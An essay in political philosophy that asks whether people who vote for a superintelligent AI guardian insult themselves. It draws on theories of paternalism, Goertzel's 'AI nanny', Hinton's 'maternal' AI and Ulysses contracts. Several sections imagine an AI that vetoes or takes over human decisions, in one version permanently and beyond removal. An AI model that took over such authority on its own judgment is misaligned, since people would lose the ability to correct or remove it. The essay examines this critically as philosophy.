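# Can humanity insult itself by authorizing a superintelligent guardian?

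## Why can being looked after be an insult, and what would a superintelligent guardian be?

Paternalism means acting in place of a person's own judgment, for her good, because one thinks one's own judgment or self-control is better on the matter. Parents treat small children this way and few people mind. Between adults it has a bad name, but many people who resent interference in their own lives also think the state should require seat belts and forbid the sale of heroin, as Jessica Begon points out in *Recent Work on: Paternalism*, a survey of the philosophical debate. Even the strongest philosophical critics of paternalism mostly argue that it needs a special justification, which leaves open what about it needs justifying. One answer is that it insults the person it helps. That answer is harder to defend when the person has asked for the help, and harder still when humanity is the one asking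 and the helper is a machine.

Suppose the host of a dinner party serves no dessert because she thinks her guests are getting fat. She hasn't stopped anyone from eating cake, since the guests can buy one on the way home, but a guest who learned her reason could reasonably be annoyed. If she had skipped dessert to save money, the guests would have missed out just the same but had nothing to complain about. The example comes from Nicolas Cornell's *A Third Theory of Paternalism* (2015), a law review article that compares three explanations of what is wrong with paternalism.

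### Coercion, motive and message

Cornell argues against the simplest explanation of what is wrong with paternalism, which is that it coerces people by taking choices out of their hands. Cornell finds this assumption behind the work of Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, whose book *Nudge* recommends a "libertarian paternalism" that steers people without forbidding them anything, for instance by putting healthier food where cafeteria customers will see it first. Cornell compares two husbands. One turns up at his wife's office on a Friday with her meetings already cancelled, takes the briefcase out of her hands and, over her mild protests, marches her off to a weekend of sailing, which she loves but hardly ever does. The other respects every choice his wife makes, but he hides her phone where she will forget it, urges their daughter to call the office and say she misses her mother, and lets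 work messages go astray. Only the first uses force, yet the second seems to treat his wife worse. The secrecy may explain some of the discomfort, but Cornell doubts that people who object to the cafeteria's layout would be satisfied by signs explaining it. Cornell admits that the sailing example is slightly loaded. The weekend would look different if that husband were a habitual meddler.

A second explanation locates the insult in the helper's motive. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin, whose definition Cornell quotes, counts an act as paternalist when one person substitutes her judgment or agency for another's, on a matter within the other's control, because she regards her own as superior. Shiffrin finds in that motive "a special sort of insult". This explains the dessert case, since only the host's reasons differ between the two dinners. Cornell has three replies. First, motives bear on how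 much blame a person deserves, while paternalism is supposed to count against the act itself. A man who gives his dying wife the only cure, believing it is poison, is a villain, but it is certainly permissible for him to give it to her. Second, people can be paternalistic by accident. A park ranger might ban climbing on some rocks to protect the lichens, without ever thinking of the climbers, who take the sign as a judgment on their safety. Third, laws have no single motive. Some legislators vote for a motorcycle helmet law to protect riders, others to cut hospital bills, and others because a helmet manufacturer made large donations. The ranger example is the weakest of these replies. Cornell concedes that the climbers may have misread her, and it isn't obvious that any insult remains once she mentions the lichens. The point about laws is harder to answer, especially as the number of voters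 grows.

Cornell explains the wrong of paternalism by the message an act carries, which may be one that nobody intended. On Cornell's view, A treats B paternalistically if and only if A's act brings B some benefit (though it may leave her worse off overall) and implies that A is the better judge of B's good or, where the trouble is weak will, that A is better at running a life. Paternalism is wrong when, and because, that message is offensive. Philosophers call this an expressive wrong, a wrong that an act does through what it expresses about a person, and "the insult" is a shorter name for it. *On the expressive theory of paternalism*, a later article on Cornell's view, finds hints of it in Shiffrin and in Jonathan Quong, and Cornell agrees that the distance from Shiffrin is small. Cornell and Shiffrin both think paternalism insults people, but they disagree about whether the insult lies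 in the helper's motive or in the outward meaning of the act.

Three details of the message account matter for a guardian that really is wiser than its wards. First, a claim to know better can be insulting even when it is true, just as a stranger who tells a passer-by that she is overweight cannot excuse himself by being right. Second, a limited claim to know better ("baked goods are your great vice") can be compatible with respect between equals, and Cornell thinks the offence begins when the claim becomes one of wholesale superiority. Third, some help doesn't imply that the helper knows better. Daylight saving time gets people out of bed earlier for their own benefit, but a worker whose employer wants her from nine to five cannot shift her day alone, however good her judgment, and the government can give her that reason for the policy. Cornell therefore doesn't count the policy as paternalism,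 because the test is which justifications are available for it, regardless of what policymakers had in mind.

### Asking for a guardian

A guardian is a person, body or machine with power to decide for others in their interest, even against their wishes at the time. Suppose a widower who keeps sending money to telephone swindlers signs a paper that lets his daughter run his bank account and refuse payments, including payments he asks for. His signature is an authorization, which is an act, such as a signature or a vote, that gives another the right to decide. His neighbour authorized nothing, but after her stroke a court put her son in charge of her money, and she has come to think he does it well. Her approval is an endorsement, which people can give to an arrangement they live under whether or not they ever authorized it. The widower may well come to regret signing and no longer endorse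 the arrangement he authorized, but his daughter can refuse payments as long as the paper is in force.

Both of them live in wardship, the status of people under a guardian. Wardship doesn't depend on how often the guardian steps in. In a month when the daughter blocks nothing, her father still spends only because she allows it.

Authorizations also have limits. Cornell remarks that people who accept a dinner invitation give the host some control over how they will enjoy the evening, but none over their weight. Suppose, though, that the guests write beforehand to ask for no dessert because they have no self-control. Their request removes the insult of withholding dessert if the insult lay in the host deciding for them unasked. But if it lay in the judgment that they are unfit to manage their own appetites, the request leaves that judgment in place, and asking may amount to agreeing with the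 insult.

Begon gives Gerald Dworkin's definition of paternalism as the standard one: interference with a person against her will. By that definition, the guests who wrote the letter have escaped paternalism, but it doesn't settle whether they have also escaped the insult or have started insulting themselves.

### Nannies, mothers and moral authorities

A superintelligence is an AI system far better than any human or human institution at nearly every intellectual task. As a guardian, it would watch for dangers or mistakes within its remit, work out what human interests required, and block or replace the human decision. The closest thing to a specification is *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011). It describes a system roughly as far above humans as humans are above apes, with access to worldwide surveillance and command of a great many robots. The system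 would suppress technologies that threatened its mission, help to end disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of basic goods, and cede control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a figure Goertzel admits is arbitrary. Goertzel's argument for it was that technology keeps putting more destructive power within reach of fewer and less capable people, faster than human institutions can keep watch. In *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity*, Goertzel (2012) added the option of holding off the Singularity, a runaway growth of machine intelligence, for ever rather than only until people understood it better.

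Goertzel chose the image of a nanny because a nanny watches over children while they grow up and then leaves. When a critic asks how the nanny would catch people building something smarter than itself, Goertzel uses a less flattering comparison, a bright, friendly person supervising a room full of chimps. The 2011 essay also gives the nanny a strong inhibition against doing anything that a large majority of humans would oppose if they knew of it in advance. This offers some protection, but it isn't authorization or endorsement, because the machine only predicts what people would object to and nobody has to vote or approve. Goertzel thought it conceivable that powerful governments would cooperate to install the nanny, or that one party would install it without asking permission. Goertzel called the idea odious in the way that government is odious.

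Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work on neural networks underlies much of today's AI, prefers a mother as the model for superintelligence. At a Las Vegas conference in August 2025, he said that keeping AI submissive would not work, and that developers should find a way to build in "maternal instincts" so that the systems still cared about people after surpassing them (Matt Egan, CNN, *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*). He pointed to "a mother being controlled by her baby", the only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. Strictly, he was proposing that AI care for people, not that it rule them. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, also understood the idea as AI protecting people without controlling them.

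Some of Hinton's other remarks lean toward guardianship. On one of his slides, AI mothers want humans to realize their "full but rather limited potential", according to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*. A hostile opinion piece in TechCentral.ie quotes him preferring mothers to assistants because people can dismiss an assistant, but "you can't fire your mother". Hinton was still urging the idea at the Starmus festival in Tenerife in October 2026, though EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026) reports that he also wondered whether a protective drive would last in systems that can rewrite their own code. ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026), a wire story from the same day, presented a choice between an obedient assistant and a mother programmed to care for a helpless baby.

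The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, an old friend of Hinton's, rejected the whole picture at the 2025 conference. No human, Li told CNN, "should be asked or should choose to let go of our dignity". The words "or should choose" imply that giving up our dignity in this way would be wrong even if we chose to do it.

Two Cambridge philosophers, Huw Price and Karina Vold, describe something like a guardian without recommending one. They argue that people often behave terribly, and a powerful machine that merely matched human conduct would amplify the worst of it. Safety therefore calls for machines that are morally better than people as well as cleverer, and anyone who gives machines general intelligence will "need to give them moral authority, too". But Price and Vold worry that such machines might stop people from favouring their own tribe or, in a nearer case, take over decisions about health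 spending that senior doctors now make. They ask whether people are ready for "ethical overlords" and for life in "a well-curated moral zoo".

Not all of that would be paternalism. A machine that stops one nation from starving another acts for the victim's sake, so the aggressor can't complain that it is being controlled for its own good. The line is harder to draw for humanity as a whole, because the guardian restrains and protects the same people.

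### The guardian vote

None of these authors describes humanity voting to become a ward, although Goertzel does suggest developing the nanny through an open and democratic process. Suppose that 70% of adults vote for a superintelligent guardian in a world referendum, and that the guardian is as able and benevolent as promised and keeps to its mandate. These are large assumptions, and they set aside whether anyone could build such a guardian safely. There are four versions of the vote, and each after the first changes one feature of the previous version.

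| Version | What the guardian may do | Reason on the ballot | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Veto nuclear launches and engineered pandemics, nothing else | States cannot trust one another | Ten years, then lapses unless renewed |
| 2 | The same | Humans judge badly | The same |
| 3 | Decide all major public questions | Humans judge badly | The same |
| 4 | Decide all major public questions | Humans judge badly | Permanent |

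The reason in version 1 is similar to the one for daylight saving time. Every government may see that a world without nuclear launches would be better and still keep its missiles ready because it cannot count on the others.

Version 2 changes one sentence on the ballot and leaves the guardian's powers and term the same. Anyone who thinks coercion is what makes paternalism wrong must therefore judge the two versions alike. Anyone who looks to motive has to ask what billions of voters had in mind, and many of those who approved version 2 may have been thinking about a hostile neighbour rather than human judgment. On the message account, the new sentence seems as if it should matter, but Cornell's test makes this less clear. The test depends on which justifications are available, and the inoffensive one from the first ballot is still available for the second, even though the voters adopted the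 other.

Version 3 extends the guardian's authority from two catastrophes to budgets, treaties, schools and everything else of that size, so the claim about human judgment is no longer limited. Cornell thinks democratic paternalism is easier to bear because citizens take turns, as when I vote to make you wear a seat belt and you vote to make me wear a helmet. Version 3 disrupts this, because there may be no subject on which people could look after a superintelligence in return.

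In version 4 the guardian is permanent. Under version 3, voters who had tired of it could remove it after ten years by not renewing its mandate, but under version 4 neither they nor anyone born later has that option. One of the five premises of Goertzel's 2011 argument for a nanny was that a permanent constraint on new technology would be undesirable.

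## Does consent take the insult out of paternalism?

In every version of the guardian vote, 70% of adults ask for the guardian. Philosophers who write about paternalism mostly agree that asking makes a difference, but they disagree about what difference it makes. Their disagreement is easier to follow when the case involves one person rather than billions.

Fox (2019), in *What's Special About the Insult of Paternalism?*, imagines that Angus has decided to give up smoking. His brother Malcolm knows that Angus weakens when he sees his favourite brand and that the first week is the worst, so every morning Malcolm buys up all the cartons in the local shops. Malcolm violates none of Angus's rights, but he treats him like a child, because he works around him when he could have talked to him. In a different case, a smoker hands her cigarettes to a friend and asks him to hide them for a month. Like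 Malcolm, the friend doubts that she could hold out alone and puts cigarettes out of her reach. Hardly anyone would accuse him of insulting her, but it is harder to explain why he doesn't.

### Supplying the missing judgment

The most direct answer is that the friend isn't being paternalistic at all. Cholbi (2016), in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, reaches this answer by arguing that paternalists interfere with a person's rational will, whether or not they also restrict her freedom. Normally a person judges what would be good and then acts on her judgment. A paternalist substitutes his own judgment for hers. He must therefore believe that he is the better judge, since otherwise he would have no reason to intervene. This belief can be quite narrow. Someone may trust his own judgment over his sister's about money but not about food, and he need only be competent with money where she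 is a beginner.

When someone consents to being helped, the helper acts on her judgment instead of substituting his own. The smoker has judged that she will do better with her cigarettes out of reach, and her friend carries out that judgment. He may still believe that he has more self-control than she does, but paternalism, as Cholbi understands it, requires both that belief and the substitution. The consent needs to be only "minimally rational", a phrase Cholbi doesn't define.

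The argument shows only that the friend isn't being paternalistic. If he tells the smoker he has lost the cigarettes when they are in his desk, her request doesn't excuse the lie. Cholbi does think consent can authorize force, as when a psychiatric patient signs a Ulysses contract, which asks others to hold her to her present choice and ignore any later attempt to cancel it. Whether a choice can still authorize anything once the person is fighting it is a separate and harder question.

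Cholbi and Cornell also disagree about whether the intrusion or the insult is more basic. Cholbi says in a footnote that the intrusion is basic and that paternalism insults people because it intrudes on their agency. If he is right, consent that removes the intrusion also removes the insult, and we don't need to ask what the act meant. Cornell treats the insult as basic, so on his theory consent has to work by changing the message the act sends. A request is then one more fact about the context, like a good marriage or a shared smoking habit, and it may change the message a great deal or hardly at all.

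Cholbi's footnote fits awkwardly with his main text, where he describes the wrong as having two sides, treating someone as inferior and interfering with her will, neither of which is more basic or separable from the other. He also grants that people can treat others as inferior without being paternalistic. Suppose the friend hides the cigarettes exactly as the smoker asked but privately feels contempt for her. Cholbi's argument shows that the friend isn't a paternalist, but not that there is nothing wrong with how he regards her.

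### How much a request hands over

Cholbi also ranks paternalistic acts. He imagines a recovered alcoholic who wants her adult son never to drink. She might try to keep him ignorant of alcohol's appeal by choosing restaurants that don't serve it, changing the channel when advertisements for it come on and driving off friends who drink. This would tamper with his power of recognition, the ability to see something as worth choosing. Or she might exaggerate the dangers of drink, which would tamper with his power of discrimination, the ability to weigh possible aims and settle on some of them. If he has already decided not to drink, she might conceal that a hard-drinking companion called to invite him out. That would affect only his power of satisfaction, the ability to carry out what he has chosen.

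All of these involve deceit, so deceit can't explain why some seem worse than others. Cholbi thinks the censorship is the worst because it determines what the son has available to weigh and pursue, and because it shows the deepest mistrust. The mother who conceals the invitation shares her son's aim and doubts only that he can stick to it. The ranking compares ways of interfering with the same aim, so a person might well object more to someone blocking her way to church than to someone misleading her about brands of pasta.

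Cholbi built the ranking for help that nobody requested, but it is also a good guide to how much control a person gives up by requesting help. The smoker has chosen her aim and asks for help in keeping to it. She would give up much more if she asked her friend to decide whether she should smoke. Versions 1 and 2 of the guardian vote resemble the smoker's request, since almost everyone already wants to avoid nuclear war and engineered plagues. Version 3 lets the guardian choose between hospitals and tax cuts. It also gives the guardian authority over schools, which may affect what the next generation thinks is worth wanting.

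This puts some strain on the idea that consent supplies the missing judgment. The smoker's request already contains the judgment her friend acts on, but a voter in version 3 judges only that the guardian should decide. She has no view about the treaty it will sign six years later, and the judgment behind that treaty will be the guardian's. A defender of Cholbi could reply that the voter judged the guardian better able to decide, and that this covers what it does afterwards, much as a patient's consent to an operation covers incisions she didn't individually approve. The reply works well for the widower who signed his bank account over to his daughter, because he knows roughly which payments she will refuse. It becomes less convincing as the remit widens. Cholbi writes of consent to being treated "in a particular way", but his argument doesn't determine how particular that way has to be.

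### Not paternalistic, permissible, or beyond complaint

Cholbi describes one possible effect of consent, which is to make an act not paternalistic. Consent might have a weaker effect. It might leave the act paternalistic but make it permissible, or leave the act just as objectionable and only remove the person's right to complain. People who say "but she asked for it" can mean any of these.

Husak, in *Paternalism and Consent*, agrees with Cholbi about consent given at the time. In his example, a father withholds ice cream from four-year-old Billy until Billy eats his vegetables. Husak thinks that if Billy were precocious enough to see the point and eat them willingly, his father would have threatened to treat him paternalistically without having to do it. Most people would similarly say of the cigarettes that, as long as the smoker is content with the arrangement, her friend is doing her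 a favour.

Not every definition of paternalism delivers this result. Under Jonathan Quong's, which Fox quotes, a person acts paternalistically when he tries to improve another's welfare or interests because of a negative judgment about her ability to manage the matter herself. Her wishes are not part of the definition, so a friend who hides the cigarettes at the smoker's request is a paternalist if he does it because he doubts her willpower. (He is not if he thinks she would manage perfectly well and is only humouring her.) Quong regards paternalistic acts as presumptively wrong because they treat an adult as though she were unable, at least for the moment, to pursue her own good rationally. The friend doesn't seem to treat the smoker this way, since handing over her cigarettes is a sensible way to pursue her own good and he is helping her do it. But to reach this answer, Quong would have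 to give weight to her request, which his definition leaves out.

Shiffrin's definition gives consent a larger role because, like Cholbi's account, it requires a substitution. But permission isn't all that matters. In a passage quoted in Groll's *Paternalism and Rights* (2018), Shiffrin allows that someone may stay within his own rights and still behave paternalistically, if his only motive is disrespect for another person's agency and he aims to manoeuvre around it. This suggests that a request helps mainly because the helper no longer acts behind the other person's back. If a smoker asks a friend to hide the cigarettes, and the friend also quietly asks the corner shop not to serve the smoker, the friend is acting behind the smoker's back again.

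In Groll's account, consent is what makes paternalism permissible. He describes Fatima, who is damaging her hearing at loud concerts, and her friend Rob, who hides his car keys so that she can't borrow his car to get to one. Rob has every right to his keys, yet many people would call this paternalism and feel uneasy about it. To explain the unease, Groll proposes that a competent adult has a right to be the only one who acts solely, or overridingly, for the sake of her own good. Other people need her authorization to help her in this way, though they often have it implicitly. For example, donors to Oxfam assume that the recipients want the money, and would hesitate if they learned otherwise.

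Groll says that authorization has no bearing on whether an act is paternalistic, only on whether it is wrong. By that standard, the friend with the cigarettes acts paternalistically but not wrongly. But later in the same chapter, Groll says that romantic partners make an "authority swap", a loose permission to look after each other, and that what they do under it is typically neither paternalistic nor a violation of rights. He says the same of a professor who makes reluctant students hand in drafts. These statements are inconsistent, but that matters little here, because either way the friend violates no right of the smoker who authorized him. Groll once thought that an insulting motive was what made paternalism wrong, but he has mostly abandoned that view, so for him authorization doesn't have to remove an insult.

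"Permissible though paternalistic" is a stranger idea for anyone who thinks paternalism is an insult. When a guest of honour agrees to a comic roast, nobody wrongs her, but the jokes are still insulting and wouldn't work otherwise. If asking for a guardian were like this, consent would give the guardian permission to insult people. The cigarette case doesn't seem to be like the roast, because nobody can point to an insult that the smoker has agreed to put up with. The guardian case might be like the roast if the ballot includes a statement that humans judge badly.

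Suppose, finally, that consent only blocks complaints. Thomas Hobbes held a similar view, that subjects who authorize a sovereign cannot accuse it of injuring them. On the fourth day the smoker complains that her friend is treating her like a baby, and he reminds her that it was her idea. His answer is fair and may well silence her, but it doesn't show that she is wrong. Her sister, who asked for nothing, can still make the same complaint. The answer also covers only what the smoker requested. If her friend starts telling colleagues that she can't be trusted with anything, the smoker can still complain about that.

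Cornell gets close to this third idea without using consent. In one of his examples, two smokers who have often talked of quitting together fly to northern Canada for a two-week fishing trip. One of them secretly unpacks the cigarettes before they leave and confesses after take-off. Cornell thinks the man who unpacked them may have done nothing wrong, partly because he smokes too, which weakens any suggestion that he is generally the better judge. His friend didn't agree to this, but with a little humility about his own record, he can't reasonably complain. Cornell prefers this argument because he distrusts appeals to consent in ordinary cases. Odysseus ordered his sailors to tie him to the mast before they passed the Sirens, but most people who are treated paternalistically gave no such order, so defenders of paternalism have to appeal to what those people would or should have agreed to.

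That doubt doesn't apply to the 70% who voted for the guardian, since their consent is real. Cornell even suggests that rejecting a democracy's self-imposed rules as paternalistic may itself be a bit paternalistic. He cites Justice Antonin Scalia, who wrote that judges would be paternalistic if they stopped the people of the states from passing laws the judges considered paternalistic, unless they had good reason to think the Constitution forbade those laws. A court that annulled the guardian vote to spare humanity an insult could be called paternalistic for the same reason.

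### When the request lies in the past

Husak gives past consent a much smaller role in justifying paternalism. In his example, Eric arrives at a party, gives his car keys to Jill and begs her not to return them if he gets drunk. Jill also finds the keys that Patricia, another guest, has misplaced. By midnight Eric and Patricia are equally drunk and both want to drive home. Husak sees no reason for Jill to return Patricia's keys but keep Eric's. He thinks keeping them is justified because it is reasonable, which depends on the size of the interference, the value of its aim, its chances of working, how badly placed the person is to decide, and whether the helper has a suitable relationship to that person.

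An earlier request can still be evidence that the person needs help, and it may shift the burden of proof onto someone who says she doesn't. Husak calls his thesis tentative because Eric's request may also have created the relationship that entitles Jill in particular to act, and no such relationship links Jill to Patricia. If Husak is right, a vote couldn't make an unreasonable guardianship reasonable, but it might show that people thought they needed a guardian and settle who was entitled to be one.

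Husak is also strict about what counts as consent. Gerald Dworkin proposed that parents' paternalism is a wager that the child will later welcome it. Husak replies with the example of a man who is heartbroken when his wife leaves him, but then marries someone he loves more. He is now glad his first wife left, but it would be absurd to say he consented to her leaving. In the terms used for the guardian, he endorses what happened but never authorized it.

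### Could a referendum be a public relations exercise?

Cornell's expressive theory makes the insult depend on what an act conveys, and governments can influence that. Jonathan Turner uses this to object to the theory in *On the expressive theory of paternalism*. He first imagines a government with a spotless libertarian record whose members come to believe that citizens don't know what is good for them. They pass laws based on this belief but give other plausible reasons in public. Because of the government's record, nobody suspects the truth, so the laws convey no insult and aren't paternalistic on the expressive theory. Turner thinks this is clearly a case of secret paternalism.

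Over many years, Turner's second government persuades its citizens that a state shows respect for people above all by looking after their well-being. They still argue about particular policies, but they no longer find it insulting that the state claims to know better. The policies, the motives behind them and their effects on people's freedom haven't changed. If paternalism is wrong only because it conveys an insult, the government has removed the wrong just by changing its citizens' minds. To meet the objection that the citizens were manipulated, Turner changes the story so that the government argues its case openly and in good faith and wins. Anyone who thinks these citizens should still feel insulted must think there is something for them to be insulted by, and Turner argues that this must be the real objection to paternalism.

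A referendum on a guardian could be a cure of the same kind. Suppose the people who drafted version 2 find that voters dislike reading that humans judge badly. They replace that sentence with the one about states not trusting each other, but they don't change their own view or the guardian's powers. On Quong's account the insult remains, because the drafters' motive is the same, but on Cornell's account the insult has probably gone. Cornell could fairly reply that mutual distrust is a good reason for the two vetoes, whatever the drafters think, and that even an insincere justification has to fit the policy. Version 3 would be much harder to disguise, because nobody could pass off control of school budgets as a remedy for distrust between nuclear powers.

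The campaign could also try to influence the voters instead of changing the wording. Cornell mentions unpublished experiments by Sunita Sah, Dena Gromet and Richard Larrick which suggest that people object less to being nudged when they have been reminded of their own weaknesses. A campaign for version 2 could spend its whole budget on such reminders. Some voters would gain the humility Cornell recommends and others would just feel worn down, but the vote count wouldn't distinguish them.

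Still, people who vote for a guardian give it powers it didn't have, whereas the citizens in Turner's story only come to feel differently about powers their government was already using. For Cholbi and Groll this difference is what matters, because a vote, unlike a change of attitude, can supply a judgment or an authorization. Turner's objection therefore counts against the claim that a referendum removes the insult by changing what guardianship means, but not against the claim that it removes the intrusion. The way the campaign is run can still spoil the consent. Cholbi, drawing on work by George Tsai, notes that people can offer someone good reasons disrespectfully, for instance by overwhelming her with them while pressing for a quick decision. A referendum held three weeks after the publication of a thousand-page mandate would come close to that.

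Turner himself objects to paternalism because it reduces autonomy. The size of the reduction depends on how forceful the interference is, how many choices it affects and how valuable the lost options were. Consent doesn't obviously reduce any of these. The smoker loses one option for a month, whether or not she asked to. Under version 3 the losses would be enormous, and a voter who approved of them would have used her autonomy to give much of it up. Turner does mention one loss that a vote might repair. He thinks people whose government constantly steers them may feel alienated, partly because they no longer help to write the rules. Those who voted for the guardian did help to write one rule, but they may not help to write any important ones after it.

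### Respect, care and low opinions

Fox thinks that paternalism carries no special insult, though philosophers have looked for one. He uses Stephen Darwall's distinction between recognition respect, which means giving proper weight to someone's equal standing as a person, and appraisal respect, which is esteem for what she is good at. Serena Williams deserves more appraisal respect on a tennis court than Fox does, but the same recognition respect. A paternalist who overrides someone fails to show her recognition respect, as does a burglar who takes her television. But the paternalist acts out of care. Fox argues that this softens the insult, because it acknowledges that she matters for her own sake, and that it gives the paternalist a partial excuse if he turns out to be wrong.

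Many people would say the opposite, that being patronized by a friend is worse than being slighted by a stranger. Fox explains this by saying that disrespect hurts more when it threatens a relationship we value. He is separating how much an insult hurts from how bad it is. This distinction is reasonable, but it makes his claim about softening hard to test against anyone's experience.

On Fox's view, the friend who waits until the smoker asks for help, and then does what she asked, shows her recognition respect because he treats her as the person entitled to decide. His low opinion of her willpower is a matter of appraisal, and Fox agrees with David Enoch that nobody has a moral claim to other people's good opinion. Someone who denies that Williams is a great tennis player, for example, is mistaken but does not wrong her. Fox's view conflicts with Cornell's, on which an accurate remark about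 a person's failings can still insult her.

Care softens the insult of paternalism only if it is care for the person as an individual. Fox imagines an impartial utilitarian who interferes in people's lives to maximize total happiness. He might make someone happier without caring about her, because merely aiming at her good doesn't amount to caring about her. A superintelligent guardian could likewise serve human interests reliably just because its builders gave it that goal. The word "benevolent" in the guardian vote doesn't settle whether it would also care about anyone. If it didn't, its wards would face the full insult Fox describes, except to the extent that their own request for a guardian had already removed it.

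### The widower's signature

On a day when the widower still stands by the paper he signed, his daughter blocks a payment to a swindler. On Cholbi's view, she is carrying out her father's judgment. On Groll's, she violates none of his rights as long as she limits herself to his bank account. Husak would ask whether blocking the payment was reasonable, and would ask the same if there were no paper. By Quong's definition, she is a paternalist if she acts because of doubts about her father, whether or not he signed. On Fox's view, she respects his standing by acting on his instructions, and she does so out of affection.

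Cornell's verdict would depend on what the arrangement conveys. If the widower admits in the paper to one weakness, that he can't resist a persuasive voice on the telephone, his daughter can agree with him and still regard him as an equal. If he declares that he is no longer fit to run his life, she repeats a much larger claim by accepting, and his having made it first doesn't obviously make it less insulting.

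Both before and after he signed, the daughter thought her father was worse than she was at judging these calls. His consent can't remove that belief, because he now shares it and consented for that reason. Cholbi offers a way to defend this. He argues, following Ian Carter, that respect normally requires us to set aside what we know about how well other people reason, provided they are minimally competent. But a man who asks for help with his weakness has himself asked for it to be considered, so his daughter can hardly be blamed for considering it.

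That works for a belief about telephone calls, but it is less clear that it works for a belief about someone's judgment in general. Fox cites Rosa Terlazzo's warning that people who regard others as damaged creatures, unable to tell what is in their own interest, can end up dismissing them as less than full equals. A low enough appraisal, applied widely enough, begins to threaten recognition respect too. The voters who approve version 3 share with their guardian a belief about the whole species' judgment on every major public question, while the widower and his daughter share a belief about one old man and one bank account.

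## What do Ulysses contracts show about binding oneself in advance?

A smoker who has asked a friend to hide her cigarettes may demand them back on the fourth day. The friend was doing what she wanted until then, but now he has two conflicting instructions from her.

The most famous case of this kind is in the *Odyssey*. Ulysses (the Latin name for Odysseus) has to sail past the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. On Circe's advice, he plugs his crew's ears with wax and orders them to tie him to the mast and leave him there however much he begs. When he hears the song, he struggles to get loose, but the crew sail on. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) asks how the shipmates know whether to trust the Ulysses who gave the order or the one who begs for release.

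A Ulysses contract has the same structure. *Binding the Self* (Franklin-Hall 2023) describes it using two times. At time 1, a person gets a helper to agree to hold her to her present intention at time 2, and to ignore her if she then tries to cancel. The second promise separates a Ulysses contract from ordinary consent. A patient who has signed a form for an operation can still call it off on the way to the theatre, and the surgeon must then stop. Cholbi argued that a helper with consent is not a paternalist because he carries out the person's own judgment. But at time 2 the person bound by a Ulysses contract has made two conflicting judgments, and her current one is that the helper should let her go.

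People can still have good reasons to want such an agreement. Radoilska (2012), in *Autonomy and Ulysses Arrangements*, points out that without the rope Ulysses could either avoid the island and never hear the song, or approach it and die. The rope let him hear the song and live. Radoilska therefore treats his self-binding as a model case of self-determination. She also gives a more ordinary example, in which someone books a cinema ticket on Tuesday because he knows he will otherwise do nothing all weekend. The ticket is a much weaker constraint than the rope, because he can still decide on Saturday to stay at home.

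### Which self should win?

The economist Thomas Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, asked whose side we should take when someone wants our help against his own later wishes. Someone may simply plan for an ordinary change of mood, as when a hotel guest who expects to want the late film makes sure that his room has a television. Schelling meant cases like that of a guest who expects to want the same film and asks for a room without a television, so that his later self can't watch it. He doubted that this guest had any inner referee who could decide between his earlier and later selves, because the two are never in charge at the same time.

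His main example comes from an early film of *Moby Dick*. Ahab has lost a leg to the whale, and the ship's blacksmith comes to seal the stump with a red-hot iron while three sailors hold him down. Ahab begs them not to. He is perfectly lucid until the iron touches him, and he knows what an untreated wound would do. The case raises the same question as a Ulysses contract, though it isn't one, because Ahab hadn't asked anyone beforehand to hold him. Nearly everyone sides with the sailors.

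Schelling did too at first, because in Ahab's place he would have thanked them afterwards. Then he wondered whether his thanks would prove that they were right. If someone hurt a stranger to save Schelling's life, Schelling's gratitude wouldn't show that this was right, and the Ahab who recovers similarly benefits from the pain of the Ahab who burns. He also imagined learning, just after he had thanked his rescuers, that his other leg was infected, and asked whether he would take back his thanks for fear that they would do it again. He tentatively concluded that he could no more weigh an hour of agony against the rest of a life than he could weigh one person's pain against another's pleasure. People decide such cases by taking sides, usually when they are comfortable themselves. Schelling reminded himself that he wrote about getting out of bed only when he was awake, so the self that might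 have preferred to stay there had no say.

The example of the second leg suggests a partial answer. Someone who has felt the iron once, and who then asks her friends to hold her down next time, knows the matter from both sides. Her request deserves more trust than a request from someone who has never felt it. (Ulysses had only Circe's word for what the song would do to him.)

In a footnote, Schelling mentions a different test. Usually only one of the two selves plans ahead and tries to constrain the other, and the philosopher Jon Elster proposed treating the one that does as the authentic self. The test gives the expected answer for Ulysses and the smoker. But a woman with anorexia can plan ahead too. She might make a friend promise to keep food from her even if she begs for it, and few people would want the friend to keep that promise.

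### Values that are still hers

Franklin-Hall's condition handles the anorexia case better. On his view, a person has authority to enter a Ulysses contract only insofar as her will at time 1 expresses certain values better than her will at time 2 does, and those values must still be attributable to her at time 2. Her earlier will doesn't gain authority merely because it came first or because she planned. When the woman with anorexia begs for food, her plea may well express what she cares about better than her earlier instructions did, and if so, the instructions don't bind her.

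Suppose a woman with bipolar disorder writes, while she is well, that her savings and her marriage matter most to her, and asks her doctors to admit her if she becomes manic. During a manic episode she wants to spend the savings on a racehorse and refuses to be admitted. If she still cares about the savings and the marriage, and the mania only keeps her from acting on that, her written request should outweigh her refusal. If she stopped caring about them a year ago, after long thought, the request no longer expresses her values and the doctors can't rely on it.

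Someone else must decide which values are still hers, at a moment when she may be denying that she holds them. A doctor who tells a patient that she doesn't really want what she says she wants is claiming to know her better than she knows herself, which is a larger claim than knowing about medicine. On Cornell's account of the insult, that is about as offensive as a message can get. A distinction in Ben-Moshe's *Internal and External Paternalism* (2023) helps a little. A paternalist may think a person mistaken by a standard within her own outlook or by one wholly external to it. Franklin-Hall's condition requires the first kind of standard. But Ben-Moshe counts a person's "true" or "ideal" self as part of her own outlook, and the less that self resembles anything she has ever said, the harder it is to tell the two kinds apart. The best protection is for her to have written her values down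 herself, though a document can't show that she hasn't changed since.

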